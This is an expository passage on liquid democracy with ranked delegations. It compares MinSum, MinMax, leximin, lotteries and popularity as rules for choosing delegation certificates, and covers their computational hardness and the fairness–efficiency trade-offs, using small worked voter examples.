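This method can assign direct votes freely because MinMax treats all levels within the limit as equal. That is also why MinMax allows dominated certificates and why it is easier to compute than MinSum. MinSum counts every place lost, so the method would also have to find which voters should move down and the smallest number that is enough.

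With both ORs and ANDs on the ballots, even MinMax loses this advantage. An early yes settles an OR and an early no settles an AND, so neither is a safe choice for a voter who could be given either. The hardness proof requires ballots with three entries. If no ballot has more than two, the largest level is 1 when everyone can have their first choice and 2 otherwise, so a single check is enough.

### Why one OR is enough to make MinSum hard

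The proof for MinSum shows that a fast method for finding MinSum certificates would also solve vertex cover, which is known to be NP-hard. Vertex cover is like asking whether K cameras, placed at a town's junctions, are enough to watch every street, when each street needs a camera at one end or the other.

Tyrovolas and colleagues turn such a town into an election:

- Each junction becomes a voter whose first choice is to copy somebody who always votes no, and whose second choice is their own vote for yes. Using the second choice adds 1 to the total excess and stands for placing a camera there.
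- Each street becomes a pair of voters. The first choice of one is "yes if my partner or the voter for this end of the street votes yes", and the first choice of the other is the same for the other end. Their second choice is their own vote for no.

If there is a camera at either end of a street, that junction's voter votes yes. This settles one member of the street's pair, whose yes then settles the other, so both get their first choice. If there is no camera, each member's first choice depends on the other's vote, so one of them has to use a lower choice. The election contains K + 1 copies of each pair, so that one unwatched street adds more to the total excess than K cameras do. The smallest total excess is then at most K exactly when K cameras are enough to watch every street.

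If three junctions are joined in a triangle and one camera is available, each street has two pairs of voters. One camera leaves one street unwatched, for a total excess of 1 + 2 = 3. Two cameras leave none unwatched, for a total of 2. The smallest possible excess is therefore 2, which is more than 1, so one camera isn't enough.

Adding more copies of each pair makes the excess from an unwatched street as large as one likes, so even a rough estimate of the smallest excess would give the answer. From this, Tyrovolas and co-authors prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a total excess within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the minimum, for any ε above zero, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. This is about as bad as it could be, because on ballots with two entries a crude method already comes within a factor of n. If not everyone can have their first choice, the minimum is at least 1,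 and giving everyone their second choice gives a total excess of at most n.

The result is less alarming when stated in levels instead of excess. On the same ballots, the sum of levels is always between n and 2n, so the crude method's sum is never more than twice the minimum. How good an approximation looks therefore depends partly on whether a first choice counts as zero or one.

These are also worst-case results, and Colley and colleagues acknowledge that modern solvers make them less of a concern in practice. Tyrovolas and co-authors suggest avoiding the difficulty with an approach based on a system in which people must decide before the election whether to act as delegates. Ordinary voters could use any one function of the delegates' votes, while delegates could name only single delegates. Cycles could then form only among the delegates, whose ballots are the easy kind.

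### Limiting how many votes a delegate holds

Other work minimizes the largest voting weight of any delegate, rather than the worst rank any voter receives. A delegate's voting weight is the number of votes they end up casting, including their own. Ana casts all four votes in (3,1,1,1) and Dee casts all four in (1,2,2,2), so MinMax does not spread power here. Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos list concentrated power and delegation cycles as separate concerns in *Modeling Liquid Democracy*.

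Concentration of voting power is a problem in existing systems. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that one Pirate Party member's "vote was like a decree", although he held no office. Li and Pournaras cite evidence that a small group of delegates also controls most of the voting power in blockchain organizations. But Kling and co-authors studied the Pirate Party's records and found that its most powerful delegates often voted with the majority and did not fully use their power to change results.

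Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*, argue against a simple cap on delegates' weight, because people could get around the cap by copying their preferred delegate's ballot outside the system. They propose instead that voters name several delegates they trust, without ranking them, and let the system choose. The system first maximises the number of votes that count, then minimises the weight of the heaviest delegate. *On Parameterized Complexity of Liquid Democracy* (2020) studies much the same problem under the name Resolve Delegation.

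On ranked ballots with direct backup votes, this aim can conflict directly with giving voters their higher choices. In the four-voter example, the only certificate in which nobody casts more than one vote is (3,3,3,2), where all four vote directly. It is the worst of the 36 certificates when judged by levels.

With single-delegate ballots, the maximum rank is also easier to minimise than the maximum weight, because MinMax can be applied by comparing each entry's level with the limit separately. But a delegate's weight depends on the choices of everyone whose vote might reach them, and these choices interact. Gölz and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of ½ log₂ v of the smallest possible maximum weight, where v is the number of direct voters, even if nobody names more than two delegates. A fast algorithm gets within a factor of 1 + ln v. With 1,000 direct voters, these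 factors are about 5 and 8.

Even so, naming a second delegate can greatly reduce the largest weight. Gölz and co-authors model an electorate that people join one at a time, with each newcomer either voting directly or choosing possible delegates at random from those already there. If newcomers name one delegate, the largest weight grows at least as fast as some power of the number of people, but if they name two, it grows no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of that number, which hardly rises. In simulations where newcomers prefer popular delegates, two options still did better than one, and a third added little. These gains depend on voters not minding which of their delegates the system uses, whereas voters who rank their delegates are worse off when the system moves them from a popular first choice to a lower-ranked one.

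## Leximin, weighted ranks and lotteries

MinMax can select the wasteful (2,2,2,2) because it compares certificates only by their largest level. Leximin compares all the levels, sorted from worst to best. Of two certificates, the better one has the smaller level at the first position where their sorted lists differ. Leximin selects the consistent certificates that no other consistent certificate beats.

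Both (1,2,2,2) and (2,1,2,2) have the sorted list 2,2,2,1. This list beats 2,2,2,2 at the fourth position. It beats 3,1,1,1 at the first position, so the comparison ends before it reaches the first choices that (3,1,1,1) gives Ben, Cal and Dee. Leximin therefore selects (1,2,2,2) and (2,1,2,2), and the result is four votes for no.

A leximin certificate is always a MinMax certificate, because the first number in the sorted list is the largest level, and leximin minimizes that number first. It is also always Pareto optimal. Suppose that c′ dominates c. Nobody is lower on their ballot in c′ and somebody is higher, so the number of voters at any given level or worse is never larger in c′ than in c, and for some level it is smaller. Take the worst such level. The sorted lists agree on everything worse than that level, and c′ has the smaller number at the first position where they differ, so leximin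 doesn't select c.

The earlier repair of MinMax, which runs MinSum on shortened ballots, also has both properties and selects the same two certificates here. The two rules give different results when the strangers Eve, Fay and Gus join. The repaired MinMax then gives sorted levels of 3,3,1,1,1,1,1, with Ana or Ben and one of the strangers at level 3. Leximin selects 3,2,2,2,1,1,1, which raises the sum of levels from 11 to 12.

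### Leximin as a sum

Tyrovolas and colleagues point out that leximin is MinSum with different weights. Instead of 1, 2 and 3, the levels have weights 1, X, X² and so on, and the rule minimises the total. X must be large enough that sparing one voter a bad level outweighs any number of smaller losses to the others. With n voters, X = n + 2 is sufficient, so for four voters the weights can be 1, 6 and 36.

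| Certificate | Levels, worst first | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2,2,2) or (2,1,2,2) | 2,2,2,1 | 19 |
| (2,2,2,2) | 2,2,2,2 | 24 |
| (3,1,1,1) or (1,3,1,1) | 3,1,1,1 | 39 |
| (2,1,3,1) or (1,2,3,1) | 3,2,1,1 | 44 |

Moving one voter from third choice to second lowers the total by 30. Even if this forces all three other voters from first choice to second, their moves add only 15.

The fast algorithm for MinSum works for any strictly increasing costs, so it also finds leximin certificates. For a million voters with six entries each, the last entry would cost about 10³⁰, which is too large for the 64-bit whole numbers that computers normally use. But the algorithm only adds, subtracts and compares costs, so a program can avoid such large numbers by counting the voters at each level and comparing the counts level by level, starting with the worst.

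Writing leximin as a sum also explains why the strangers made no difference to Ana's group. If no ballot connects two groups, the total is one group's sum plus the other's, so the rule can minimise each separately. The largest level can't be divided into a separate term for each group in this way.

When no ballot has more than two entries, certificates can differ only in who is at level 2 and how many there are, so leximin and MinSum select the same ones. As Tyrovolas and colleagues note, leximin is therefore as hard to compute as MinSum once ballots may contain an OR, and it loses the advantage that MinMax has there. (In return, it removes a flaw in MinMax by which voting directly for an option can hurt that option.)

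### The price of a third choice

On any given ballots, MinSum and leximin both minimise a total, so they can differ only in the weight they give each rank. Suppose a first choice has weight 0, a second choice 1 and a third choice t, where t is more than 1. Then the total is t for (3,1,1,1), 3 for (1,2,2,2) and t + 1 for (2,1,3,1). Minimising the total selects (3,1,1,1) and (1,3,1,1) if t is below 3, and (1,2,2,2) and (2,1,2,2) if t is above 3. If t is exactly 3, all four tie.

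Under MinSum, t is 2, because a third choice is two places below a first and a second choice is one. Under the leximin costs of 1, 6 and 36, t is 7, because the step from first to third is 35 and the step from first to second is 5. Since the rules differ on how much worse a third choice is than a second, it is hard to infer a moral view from a choice of certificate. Someone who cares only about the total, and thinks that having to vote for oneself is four times as bad as copying one's second delegate, will choose (1,2,2,2) without any concern for the worst-off.

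The ballots can't determine the value of t. Ana's ballot shows that she would rather copy Cal than vote herself, but not how strong that preference is. Tyrovolas and co-authors suggest that future work let voters attach numerical values to their options. The algorithm could easily handle such values, because it doesn't require different voters to have the same costs. But Ana could then report an enormous loss from her third choice, and the rule would make Ben vote directly instead of her.

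A fixed t is the number of voters who may drop from first choice to second in order to move one voter from third choice to first. Leximin has no such limit. When ballots have at most three entries, any t above n − 1 gives the same selection as leximin. A voter whom nobody copies can always have their first choice without closing a cycle, so sparing one voter a third choice never requires all n voters to be at level 2. With four voters, n − 1 is 3, which is where the example switches. The threshold can rise as the electorate grows. If Cal's second choice is a new voter, Eli, who would like to copy Ana or, failing that, Dee, then four people have to drop to spare Ana, and the switch comes at 4. In an electorate of a million, leximin would give 999,999 voters their second choice if that were needed to spare one voter a third. A t of 10 would still protect voters from bad levels, but it would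 limit how many others could drop to second choice to spare one voter a third.

Power sums are a common way to move gradually between a total and a maximum. They raise each voter's loss to some power p before adding. If the loss is the excess, a second choice costs 1 and a third costs 2 to the power of p. With p = 1 this is MinSum. The switch comes where 2 to the power of p equals 3, at about p = 1.58, so a sum of squares, with t = 4, already selects (1,2,2,2). For any given electorate, a large enough p gives the same selection as leximin. (Taking the p-th root of the sum and letting p grow without limit leaves only the largest excess, which is MinMax, ties included.)

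Power sums depend on whether a first choice counts as zero or one, so they are less neutral than they look compared with choosing t directly. Squaring levels instead of excesses gives the values 1, 4 and 9. Then (3,1,1,1) sums to 12 and (1,2,2,2) sums to 13, and (1,2,2,2) has the smaller sum only above about p = 2.37. So the sum of squares gives four votes for no if a first choice counts as zero and four votes for yes if it counts as one. The plain sum ranks certificates the same way in both cases, because starting from one instead of zero adds the same amount to every certificate.

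### Sharing the loss by lot

MinSum leaves a tie between (3,1,1,1) and (1,3,1,1). If a fair coin decides, Ana and Ben each have an even chance of getting their first or third choice, and Cal and Dee are certain to get their first. The expected levels are (2,2,1,1). Their total is 6, which is still the minimum, and the largest is 2, the same as the largest level under leximin. Both certificates give four votes for yes, so the coin decides whether Ana or Ben gets their third choice but doesn't affect the result of the vote.

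*Anonymous and Copy-Robust Delegations for Liquid Democracy* (Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2023) proposes a rule of this kind for ranked delegations. Breaking ties by a fixed order of voters treats people unequally, since whoever comes first bears the loss every time. The proposed rule instead gives equal weight to every certificate with the smallest sum. In the paper's model, people who delegate have no backup vote, but the idea also applies if we treat each backup vote as a separate person who votes directly.

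Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin prove that this rule is equivalent to a random walk. The walk starts at Ana and follows the ballots at random, nearly always taking the first choice, but taking the second with a small chance ε and the third with a chance of about ε². It goes back and forth between Ana and Ben for a long time, and at each step it has a chance of about ε² of ending in a direct vote by one of them. To end at Dee's direct vote, it must take three second choices in a row, which has a chance of about ε³. As ε shrinks, the walk almost certainly ends at Ana's own vote or Ben's, with equal chances. Their algorithm computes these shares in polynomial time, even when there are far too many tied certificates to list.

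A lottery that also uses the leximin certificates can do better for the worst-off. If each MinSum certificate has probability 1/6 and each leximin certificate has probability 1/3, Ana's expected level is 3/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 5/3, and Ben's is the same by symmetry. Cal and Dee are at level 1 with probability 1/3 and level 2 with probability 2/3, so their expected level is also 5/3. Choosing (3,1,1,1) with probability 1/3 and (1,2,2,2) with probability 2/3 gives all four the same expected level of 5/3.

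No lottery can bring the worst expected level below 5/3. If only one of Ana, Ben and Cal moves down, and by only one place, a cycle remains among them whatever Dee does. Every consistent certificate therefore moves the three down by at least two places in total, which makes their total excess at least 2. Their average expected excess is then at least 2/3 in any lottery, so at least one of them has an expected level of 5/3 or more.

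But equalising expected levels raises the expected total from 6 to 6⅔. It also makes the decision depend on the lottery, with a one in three chance of a unanimous yes and a two in three chance of a unanimous no. Comparing expected levels also assumes that t is 2, because it treats an even chance of a first or third choice as equivalent to a certain second choice. If t is 4, the coin toss gives Ana and Ben an expected weight of 2 each, while (1,2,2,2) gives nobody a weight above 1. The best lottery for the worst-off would then use the MinSum certificates only a fifth of the time.

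Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin interpret their shares as fractions of a vote, so no lots need to be drawn. Each of the four votes would count half through Ana and half through Ben. For the 5/3 lottery, splitting votes isn't the same as drawing lots, because every vote would be one third yes and two thirds no, and no would win for certain. Voters would also lose the simple explanation that a certificate provides, because several entries on one ballot would count at once.

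### Finding the best lottery

We can find the best lottery by hand for four voters, but with thousands there are too many certificates to list. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, show that anyone who can optimise weighted sums can still find a lottery that is leximin in expectation, meaning that it makes the smallest expected utility as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

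The method needs a solver that takes a weight for each person and returns the outcome with the largest weighted sum of utilities. When ballot entries name single delegates, we can use the MinSum algorithm, multiplying the levels on each ballot by that voter's weight and finding the smallest sum. The method also requires nonnegative utilities and an outcome worth zero to everyone. To meet these requirements, we can count a first choice as 2, a second as 1 and a third as 0, and add a dummy outcome with zero utility for everyone, which the best lottery will never use.

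The method has one round for each voter. The first round maximises the smallest expected utility. The second maximises the sum of the two smallest without lowering the minimum reached in the first, and later rounds continue in the same way. Each round is a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Its unknowns include the probability of every certificate, so there are far too many to handle directly.

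Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program in which unknowns and constraints change places. Here the dual has few unknowns, which in effect set weights on the voters, but it has a constraint for every certificate. Each constraint puts the same upper limit on a certificate's weighted sum of utilities. If the certificate with the largest weighted sum meets the limit, all the others do too, and the solver finds that certificate. The ellipsoid method, a standard technique, can solve the dual with a manageable number of such checks. From these checks, Hartman and co-authors recover a lottery over only a manageable number of certificates.

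The proof that nobody can improve on 5/3 used weights of this kind, with equal weight on Ana, Ben and Cal and none on Dee. Under these weights, all four certificates in the lottery tie for the best weighted sum. The later rounds can't improve Dee's position either, because Cal's expected level can be 5/3 only if Cal copies Dee two thirds of the time, and Dee has to vote directly whenever that happens. So the leximin lottery gives everybody an expected level of 5/3.

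In many problems the reduction makes a hard task easy. When indivisible goods are allocated among people who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values, giving each item to whoever values it most maximises the total, but finding the allocation that is best for the worst-off person is NP-hard. A lottery that is best for the worst-off in expectation is easy to find. For delegations to single people, leximin was already easy without a lottery, so the reduction adds only the lottery.

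The reduction also works with approximate solvers. If the solver guarantees a certain fraction of the best weighted sum, the lottery's guarantee is the same fraction. Hartman and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee holds when utilities are negative, as they would be if we counted places lost. Turning levels into positive utilities is harmless with an exact solver, but with an approximate one the strength of the guarantee depends on which level counts as zero.

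### Before or after the draw

Suppose Ana loses the coin toss. She gets her third choice, as she would under a rule that always gave it to her, and it isn't obvious how the toss has benefited her.

The economist Peter Diamond thought that a fair chance was worth something in itself. In 1967 he gave an example, recounted in Epstein and Segal's *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), to criticise John Harsanyi's argument that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A, or it can toss a coin to decide who gets it. One of Harsanyi's assumptions implies that if giving the good to A is as good as giving it to B, then tossing a coin is no better than giving it to A. Many people would say the coin toss is better because it gives B a chance.

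The criticism applies to MinSum. The expected total is 6 whether Ana always votes directly or a coin decides between her and Ben, so MinSum gives no reason to toss the coin. Leximin doesn't either if we apply it to the levels people end up with, which are 3, 1, 1, 1 in both cases. We can see value in the coin only if we look at people's prospects before it lands.

But valuing the toss for its own sake seems to require tossing forever. If tossing the coin is better than giving the good to A, the same reasoning seems to apply after A has won, so the government should toss again. Epstein and Segal answer that once B has had a fair chance and lost, A and B no longer have an equal claim to the good. This seems right, and it is how people usually treat a coin toss. But their answer means that a rule must take account of the chances people had in the past, which a certificate doesn't record.

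Harsanyi denied that lotteries make decisions fairer. He added that even if they did, an artificial one would be superfluous because nature has already held a lottery, and he asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". By the same reasoning, breaking ties in alphabetical order is fair enough, because people don't choose the names they are given. This argument has some force for a single vote. But over repeated votes, alphabetical order would make the same person lose every tie between Ana and Ben, while a new toss for each vote would spread the losses between them.

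Lots also help to prevent bias, an advantage that doesn't depend on the value of a fair chance. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because nothing else could guard against "partiality and oppression". In the four-voter example, reversing the order in which Li and Pournaras number the voters turned a unanimous yes into a unanimous no. Whoever sets the order may therefore be able to decide the result, which a public draw would prevent.

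Epstein and Segal also worked out how a rule could take account of both the total and a fair chance. A simple version scores a lottery by squaring the average expected utility and subtracting a penalty for how unequal the expected utilities are. Suppose a first choice is worth 3, a second 2 and a third 1. The coin toss between the MinSum certificates then beats (3,1,1,1) for any penalty above zero. With four people, the penalty can't exceed a third of the variance, or the score could fall when somebody gains. Within that limit, the coin toss also beats the equal lottery, scoring at least 6.17 against 5.44. A rule of this type would select the coin toss but wouldn't reduce the total to make everyone's chances equal.

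Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, pointed out that when an outcome is uncertain, the best choice may depend on whether we judge how people fare before or after the uncertainty is resolved. He proved that if a rule always gives Pareto optimal results and its choices don't depend on this timing, it must maximise a sum of utilities, possibly with different weights for different people. A second theorem weakens the timing condition, requiring only that planning ahead never makes people worse off, and adds the condition that removing unchosen options doesn't change the choice. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules meet these conditions. Both theorems assume that any mixture of two options is also available, so they apply to certificates only if a system allows lotteries.

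The example shows the timing effect clearly.

| Selection | Worst expected level | Expected worst level | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1,1,1) for certain | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Coin toss between the MinSum certificates | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Lottery with 5/3 for everyone | 5/3 | 7/3 | 6⅔ |
| (1,2,2,2) for certain | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The first column of numbers shows how the worst-off fare before the draw, and the second shows how they fare after it. The equal lottery is best before the draw, but (1,2,2,2) is best afterwards because the lottery leaves somebody with a third choice a third of the time. The expected total needs only one column because averaging before adding gives the same result as adding before averaging.

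Myerson gave an example in which two people can either have a utility of 4 each or toss a coin to decide who gets 10 and who gets 0. Both would choose the coin, since it gives each an expected utility of 5. Prettenthaler (2008), in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, doubts that a true egalitarian would call the result equitable. He is writing about disaster relief, which aims to help the people who turn out to be worst off, and having had good odds before a disaster doesn't help them afterwards. Gajdos and Tallon (2002), in *Fairness under Uncertainty*, make a similar argument about unemployment benefits. If people can't affect their risk of losing a job, it is hard to justify leaving some of them worse off than others once the losses have happened. On this view, a lottery over certificates seems even harder to defend, because the voting system itself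 creates the risk.

People's judgements of fairness tend to change with timing. *When Fair Isn't Fair*, by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people most often chose equal chances before the uncertainty was resolved, then switched to equal outcomes afterwards. A voting system that followed this pattern would toss the coin and, if Ana lost, move everyone to (1,2,2,2) to protect her. The toss would then achieve nothing, because (3,1,1,1) would never be the final result. A system that uses lots therefore has to commit in advance to accepting the result of the draw.

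When the same people vote often, they can get much of the benefit of a lottery without holding one. If our four voters' ballots stayed the same, they could use (3,1,1,1) one week and (1,2,2,2) for the next two. Each voter's levels would add up to 5 over the three weeks, so everyone would receive the average of 5/3 that the lottery gives only in expectation. This is fair if the three votes matter equally to everyone. If Ana cares most about the first week's question, she has as much reason to complain about the rota as about the lottery.

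## How much each rule costs by the other's standard

With only four voters, sparing Ana and Ben a third choice by moving from (3,1,1,1) to (1,2,2,2) raises the total number of places lost from 2 to 3. In larger electorates, the same protection can raise the total by much more, and going without it can leave the worst-off voter with a much lower choice.

### Two prices

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) credits the term "price of fairness" to a 2011 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis. The price is the share of the largest possible total utility that a group gives up by choosing a fair outcome. *The Efficiency of Fair Division* (Caragiannis et al., 2012) applied the idea to chores as well as goods. For chores, which impose costs, the price is the total cost of the fair outcome divided by the smallest possible total cost. Excess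 is also a cost, so we use the same ratio, which is 3/2 for our four voters.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, also measure the opposite loss, which they call the price of efficiency. It is the harm to the worst-off person when a group pursues the total. The worst-off of the four voters has an excess of 2 under MinSum and 1 under leximin, so this price is 2. (Both prices assume that one voter's lost place is comparable with another's.)

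### How high the prices can go

Let n be the number of voters and w the smallest achievable maximum excess. If w is zero, everyone gets their first choice and the rules agree, so suppose w is at least 1. Every consistent certificate gives some voter an excess of at least w, so MinSum's total is at least w. A MinMax certificate gives no voter an excess above w, so its total is at most nw. The price of fairness is therefore at most n.

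MinMax can reach this limit. Suppose Ana and Ben delegate to each other, everyone else delegates to Ana, and every ballot lists the voter's own vote second. MinSum moves one person down one place. MinMax also accepts the certificate in which all n people vote directly, which moves each of them down one place. That certificate is dominated, so most of the n places are lost because MinMax allows unnecessary moves down, not because it protects anybody.

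Leximin is a better test because it always chooses a Pareto-optimal certificate. A voter whom nobody copies always gets their first choice under leximin, so leximin's total is at most (n − 1)w. Whenever the two rules' totals differ, the smallest total must be above w. If it were exactly w, one voter would have lost w places and nobody else any, and leximin would choose that certificate too. So leximin's price of fairness is at most (n − 1)w/(w + 1), which is (n − 1)/2 when w is 1.

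An eleven-voter version of our example reaches this limit. It has a leader and ten followers, d1 to d10.

| Voter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | d1 | d2 | own vote |
| d1 to d9 | leader | the next follower | own vote |
| d10 | leader | own vote | |

With three followers instead of ten, these are the ballots of Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee.

If the leader votes directly, all ten followers can copy the leader, and the total excess is 2. A total of 1 is impossible, because moving any one voter down one place leaves the leader in a cycle. So MinSum's total is 2.

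Leximin has to avoid third choices, so the only direct vote is d10's own. The leader's vote can reach d10 only along the line of followers, so each voter from d2 to d9 copies the next one in the line. These eight voters and d10 are all at level 2. Either the leader or d1 must also be at level 2, since otherwise they would copy each other. Ten of the eleven voters therefore lose one place each, and the price of fairness is 10/2 = 5.

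For the price of efficiency, we can use the fact that no single voter can lose more places than MinSum's total, which is at most nw. MinSum's worst-off voter therefore has at most n times the excess they need to have. (The leximin total lowers this to n − 1 times.)

This can get worse with longer ballots. Suppose the leader lists d1 to d9 in order and then their own vote, as a tenth choice. Each of d1 to d9 lists the leader, then the later followers in order, then the earlier ones, and finally their own vote. The last follower, d10, keeps the old ballot. Skipping along the line no longer reduces the total drop, because a follower who copies somebody three places further along also drops three places on their ballot. Getting the leader's vote to d10 still means a total drop of 10 places from first choice, while a direct vote by the leader means a drop of 9. MinSum therefore gives the leader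 their tenth choice so that ten others get their first choice instead of their second.

The price of fairness here is only 10/9, but the price of efficiency is 9. On the shorter ballots the two prices were 5 and 2. In both cases the product is 10, which is no accident. Multiplying the prices gives

(leximin total ÷ MinSum total) × (MinSum's worst excess ÷ w).

Leximin's total is at most (n − 1)w, where w is its worst excess, and MinSum's worst excess is at most MinSum's total. The ratio of leximin's total to MinSum's, multiplied by the ratio of MinSum's worst excess to w, is therefore at most n − 1, so the two ratios can't both be very large. If protecting the worst-off greatly increases the total, MinSum doesn't treat them much worse than necessary, and if MinSum treats someone much worse than necessary, protecting them increases the total fairly little.

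### Where the count starts

The example from Colley and colleagues with a hub and 25 other voters is a larger case of the same conflict. MinSum gives the hub its fourth choice, and the sum of levels is 29. The best MinMax certificates give nobody worse than their second choice, and the sum is 51. Protecting the hub therefore raises the sum of levels by 76 percent and increases the total excess from 3 to 25, more than eight times as much.

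| Example | Total excess, MinSum and leximin | Ratio | Sum of levels, MinSum and leximin | Ratio | Worst level, MinSum and leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four voters | 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 6 and 7 | 1.17 | 3 and 2 |
| Eleven, short ballots | 2 and 10 | 5 | 13 and 21 | 1.62 | 3 and 2 |
| Eleven, long ballots | 9 and 10 | 1.11 | 20 and 21 | 1.05 | 10 and 2 |
| Twenty-six | 3 and 25 | 8.33 | 29 and 51 | 1.76 | 4 and 2 |

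Counting a first choice as one adds n to both totals, which pulls their ratio towards 1 and keeps it below 2 whenever everybody can have their second choice or better. For a leader with a thousand followers, the ratio is 500 by excess and just under 2 by levels. Both figures are correct, but excess counts only the places that the two rules make people lose, while the sum of levels also includes a fixed amount for each voter that no rule could avoid. Excess seems the better measure of what a rule does, though a ratio of 500 sounds more alarming than it should when it means that a thousand people get their second choice.

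The original definition uses shares of total utility, which requires another zero point. If a first choice is worth 2, a second 1 and a third nothing, leximin loses 17 percent of the largest possible total in the four-voter example and 40 percent in the eleven-voter example with short ballots. On this scale, it always loses less than half when everyone can have their second choice, because nobody's utility falls below 1. Lotteries also reduce the loss. Mixing the MinSum and leximin certificates in the same proportions as before, one third MinSum to two thirds leximin, gives all eleven voters an expected excess of 2/3 and cuts the loss from 40 to 27 percent.

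The general guarantees are much weaker than this. When lotteries are possible and everyone's best outcome is worth the same, Bertsimas and colleagues' limit means that protecting the worst-off loses at most a fraction 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² of the total value, where n is the number of people. That is 36 percent for four people, 69 percent for eleven and over 99 percent for a thousand. Cao and colleagues also cover people whose best outcomes differ in value, and find that the loss can be highest when one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little.

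A rule that compromises between the total and the minimum can still lose much of either. Bertsimas and colleagues study a family of rules with a parameter α for aversion to inequality, where α = 0 gives the total and larger values approach the rule that protects the worst-off. With n people, the share of the largest total that a rule achieves in the worst case shrinks roughly as n^(−α/(α + 1)), and the share of the best possible minimum shrinks roughly as n^(−1/α). For 10,000 people, ignoring constant factors, these shares are about 1/100 and 1/10,000 when α = 1, and about 1/1,600 and 1/10 when α = 4.

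But worst cases may be rare. Cao and colleagues cite work by Dickerson and co-authors showing that the price of fairness is small in a standard model of kidney exchange. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) cites a setting with random utilities in which a fair allocation approaches the largest possible total as the problem grows.

### Putting the certificates to a vote

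We could also ask the voters which certificate they prefer. Kavitha, Király and colleagues (2019), in *Popular Branchings and Their Dual Certificates*, propose comparing two certificates by majority vote. Each voter supports the one that gives them the better level and abstains if the levels are the same. A certificate is popular if it never loses such a vote. (A branching is the network formed by the delegations that a certificate uses.)

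The leximin certificate, (1,2,2,2), loses to (3,1,1,1) by three to one, because Ben, Cal and Dee prefer (3,1,1,1) and only Ana prefers (1,2,2,2). Checking the other Pareto optimal certificates shows that (3,1,1,1) and (1,3,1,1) never lose. They are the only popular certificates. With the leader and ten followers, the leximin certificate can lose by ten to one.

Like MinSum, this test favors the many over the few, but it ignores how far down their ballots voters have to go. In the eleven-voter example with long ballots, the followers would outvote the leader by the same margin if the leader's own vote were a hundredth choice instead of a tenth. MinSum would switch to the leader's side well before that point.

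Popular certificates don't always exist. In an example from Kavitha and colleagues, A and B rank each other first, as do C and D. A and C rank each other second, as do B and D, and everyone ranks their own vote third. With the voters in alphabetical order, the certificate (3,1,2,1) loses by two to one to (2,1,1,3), because A and C move up and only D moves down. In turn, (2,1,1,3) loses by two to one to (1,3,1,2), because A and D move up and only B moves down. Every certificate in this example loses to another. All three certificates above have a total excess of 3, the smallest possible, so a MinSum certificate need not be popular.

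The test for whether a certificate is popular gives each ballot entry a weight of 0 if the voter prefers it to their current entry, 1 if it is equally good, and 2 if it is worse. The current certificate then has a total weight of n, and any other has n minus its majority over the current one. The strongest challenger is therefore the certificate with the lowest total weight, and an algorithm similar to the one for MinSum finds it. That challenger's majority is the unpopularity margin, which is zero for a popular certificate.

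When ballots are rankings, with or without ties, a fast method also finds the certificate with the smallest margin. Without ties, there is always a certificate for which the ratio of opponents to supporters in any such vote is at most the logarithm of n, rounded down, and for some sets of ballots no certificate improves on this bound. *Finding popular branchings in vertex-weighted digraphs* (2021) extends the method to voters with unequal voting power.

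Popularity and fairness to the worst-off can sometimes be combined. When a popular certificate exists, Kavitha and colleagues can efficiently find one that minimizes the largest level among all popular certificates. In our four-voter example, this minimum is still 3. Limiting the power of delegates is harder, because it is NP-hard to decide whether there is a popular certificate in which at most nine others delegate to any one voter, directly or indirectly.

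If no ballot has more than two entries, the popular certificates are exactly the MinSum ones, because each voter is at level 1 or 2 and the majority between two certificates is the difference in how many first choices they give.

### Simulated electorates

Brill and colleagues tested several rules on less contrived ballots, using artificial and real social networks. Their BordaBranching rule is MinSum applied to voters who have no direct backup vote. A random group, usually a fifth of the electorate, votes directly, and everyone else ranks possible delegates. The comparison excludes voters with no route to a direct vote.

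Lacking real ranked ballots, they generated rankings in three ways:

- In friendship networks, such as Facebook's, voters rank their friends at random but tend to put those with whom they share many friends near the top.
- In networks with prominent members, such as Twitter and Slashdot, voters favor people whom many others already follow.
- In networks with weighted links, voters rank people by the strength of the link. Two of these come from Bitcoin trading platforms, where users rate how far they trust each other. Another places artificial voters at random on a plane and has them rank their nearest neighbors.

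Leximax is the rule closest to leximin in these experiments, but it works on whole paths. For each voter separately, it lists the ranks along every possible path to a direct vote, sorts each list from worst to best, and picks the path with the best sorted list. If one list is the beginning of another, it picks the path with the shorter list.

This difference matters even with four voters. If we treat each backup vote as a separate person who votes directly, Leximax selects (2,2,2,2). Ana could copy Ben, her first choice, but the ranks on her path would then be 1, 2, 2 and 2. Through Cal they are 2, 2 and 2, which Leximax selects because the list is shorter and has the same worst entries. This puts Ana at level 2 although level 1 was available, and the same happens to Ben. Leximax still keeps the largest level as low as possible, because it gives every voter a path with the lowest possible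 worst rank.

| Network | Average rank, BordaBranching | Average rank, Leximax | Largest rank, BordaBranching | Largest rank, Leximax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial friendships | 1.08 | 1.21 | 2.66 | 2.27 |
| Facebook | 1.03 | 1.08 | 5.69 | 5.69 |
| Artificial, prominent members | 1.02 | 1.05 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
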